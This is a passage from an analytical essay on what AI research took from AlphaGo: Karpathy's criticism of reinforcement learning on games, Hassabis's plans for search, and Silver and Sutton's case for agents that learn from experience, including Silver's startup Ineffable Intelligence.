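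Reasoning models probably would have appeared without AlphaGo, though perhaps later. Their training needed a pretrained model, a policy-gradient method and a way to check answers automatically, none of which depended on AlphaGo. This judgement is counterfactual, and Brown's part in o1 is the best reason to doubt it.

### Were games a misstep?

Researchers who worked on games or language models now disagree about what the field should learn from this history. In an interview with Patel (*Andrej Karpathy*), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the years researchers spent on reinforcement learning in games "a misstep". The interview attracted wide attention in October 2025 (Roytburg, 2025).

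Karpathy's view comes partly from his work on Universe, an unsuccessful OpenAI project in which an agent used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He wanted something that could do the work of an accountant, and did not see how games would lead to it. But an agent that knew nothing pressed keys almost at random and rarely earned a reward, so it had little to learn from. Developers now train similar agents successfully on top of language models. His objection is therefore mainly that reinforcement learning came too early, before pretraining had given networks enough to build on.

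The work on games produced some useful things, including experience with PPO and Brown's interest in test-time compute. Karpathy could reply that researchers would have developed both when they needed them. He was also talking mostly about Atari and the early OpenAI, so his criticism hardly applies to AlphaProof. An agent that learned office work by trial and error, without pretraining on text, would be much stronger evidence against his view.

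Hassabis wants to combine Gemini with AlphaGo's search and planning, and with specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Whether he is right depends on what "search" means. If it means tree search, the Lean prover h1 is evidence against him, because it matched AlphaProof on research conjectures without using a tree. If it includes long chains of thought and parallel attempts, most developers already agree with him, but the idea can't be credited specifically to AlphaGo. Comparing Gemini with and without tree search, using the same amount of compute, would settle whether tree search helps. DeepMind has published little about Deep Think, and none of it includes such a comparison.

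### Silver's bet on experience

Silver draws the boldest conclusion. He and Sutton argue that imitating people cannot take AI far beyond what people know, and that useful human data is running out. They suggest that an AI trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have explained a physical problem in Newton's terms, and that only experiments could have taken it further. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years from the results of their own actions.

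Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. But AlphaProof had Lean to check each proof, and most real problems have no such checker. They propose using measurable results instead. If a user wants to get fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and adjust the mixture when the user is dissatisfied.

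One difficulty is that a measurement can be a poor stand-in for what someone wants, as the picture-quality score was for MuZero's video compression. Silver and Sutton think user feedback could gradually correct such errors, but they offer no guarantee. Another difficulty is that real experience is slow. If a fitness assistant needed 44 million four-week trials, matching the number of chess games AlphaZero played, a million users taking part at once would need more than three years to complete them. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time, and see this as a possible safeguard against AI improving itself too quickly.

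Silver left DeepMind and became a director of his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in January 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest seed round, at a $5 billion valuation. Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge.

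Others share part of this view. Tworek, who left OpenAI to found Core Automation, thinks models need to keep learning while people use them. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who cofounded Oak Lab, argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep correcting what it has learned. That is also a criticism of AlphaZero, which relied on an exact simulator and finished learning before it faced its opponents.

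Language models that repeatedly went beyond human knowledge would count against Silver's claim that human data imposes a ceiling. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 may be an example, if their results are correct. Silver could answer that the results came from reinforcement learning, which reasoning models use in addition to human text. A clearer test would be a system that matched language models across many open-ended tasks with little or no human data. Ineffable Intelligence still had no product in June 2026, when *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described its plans.
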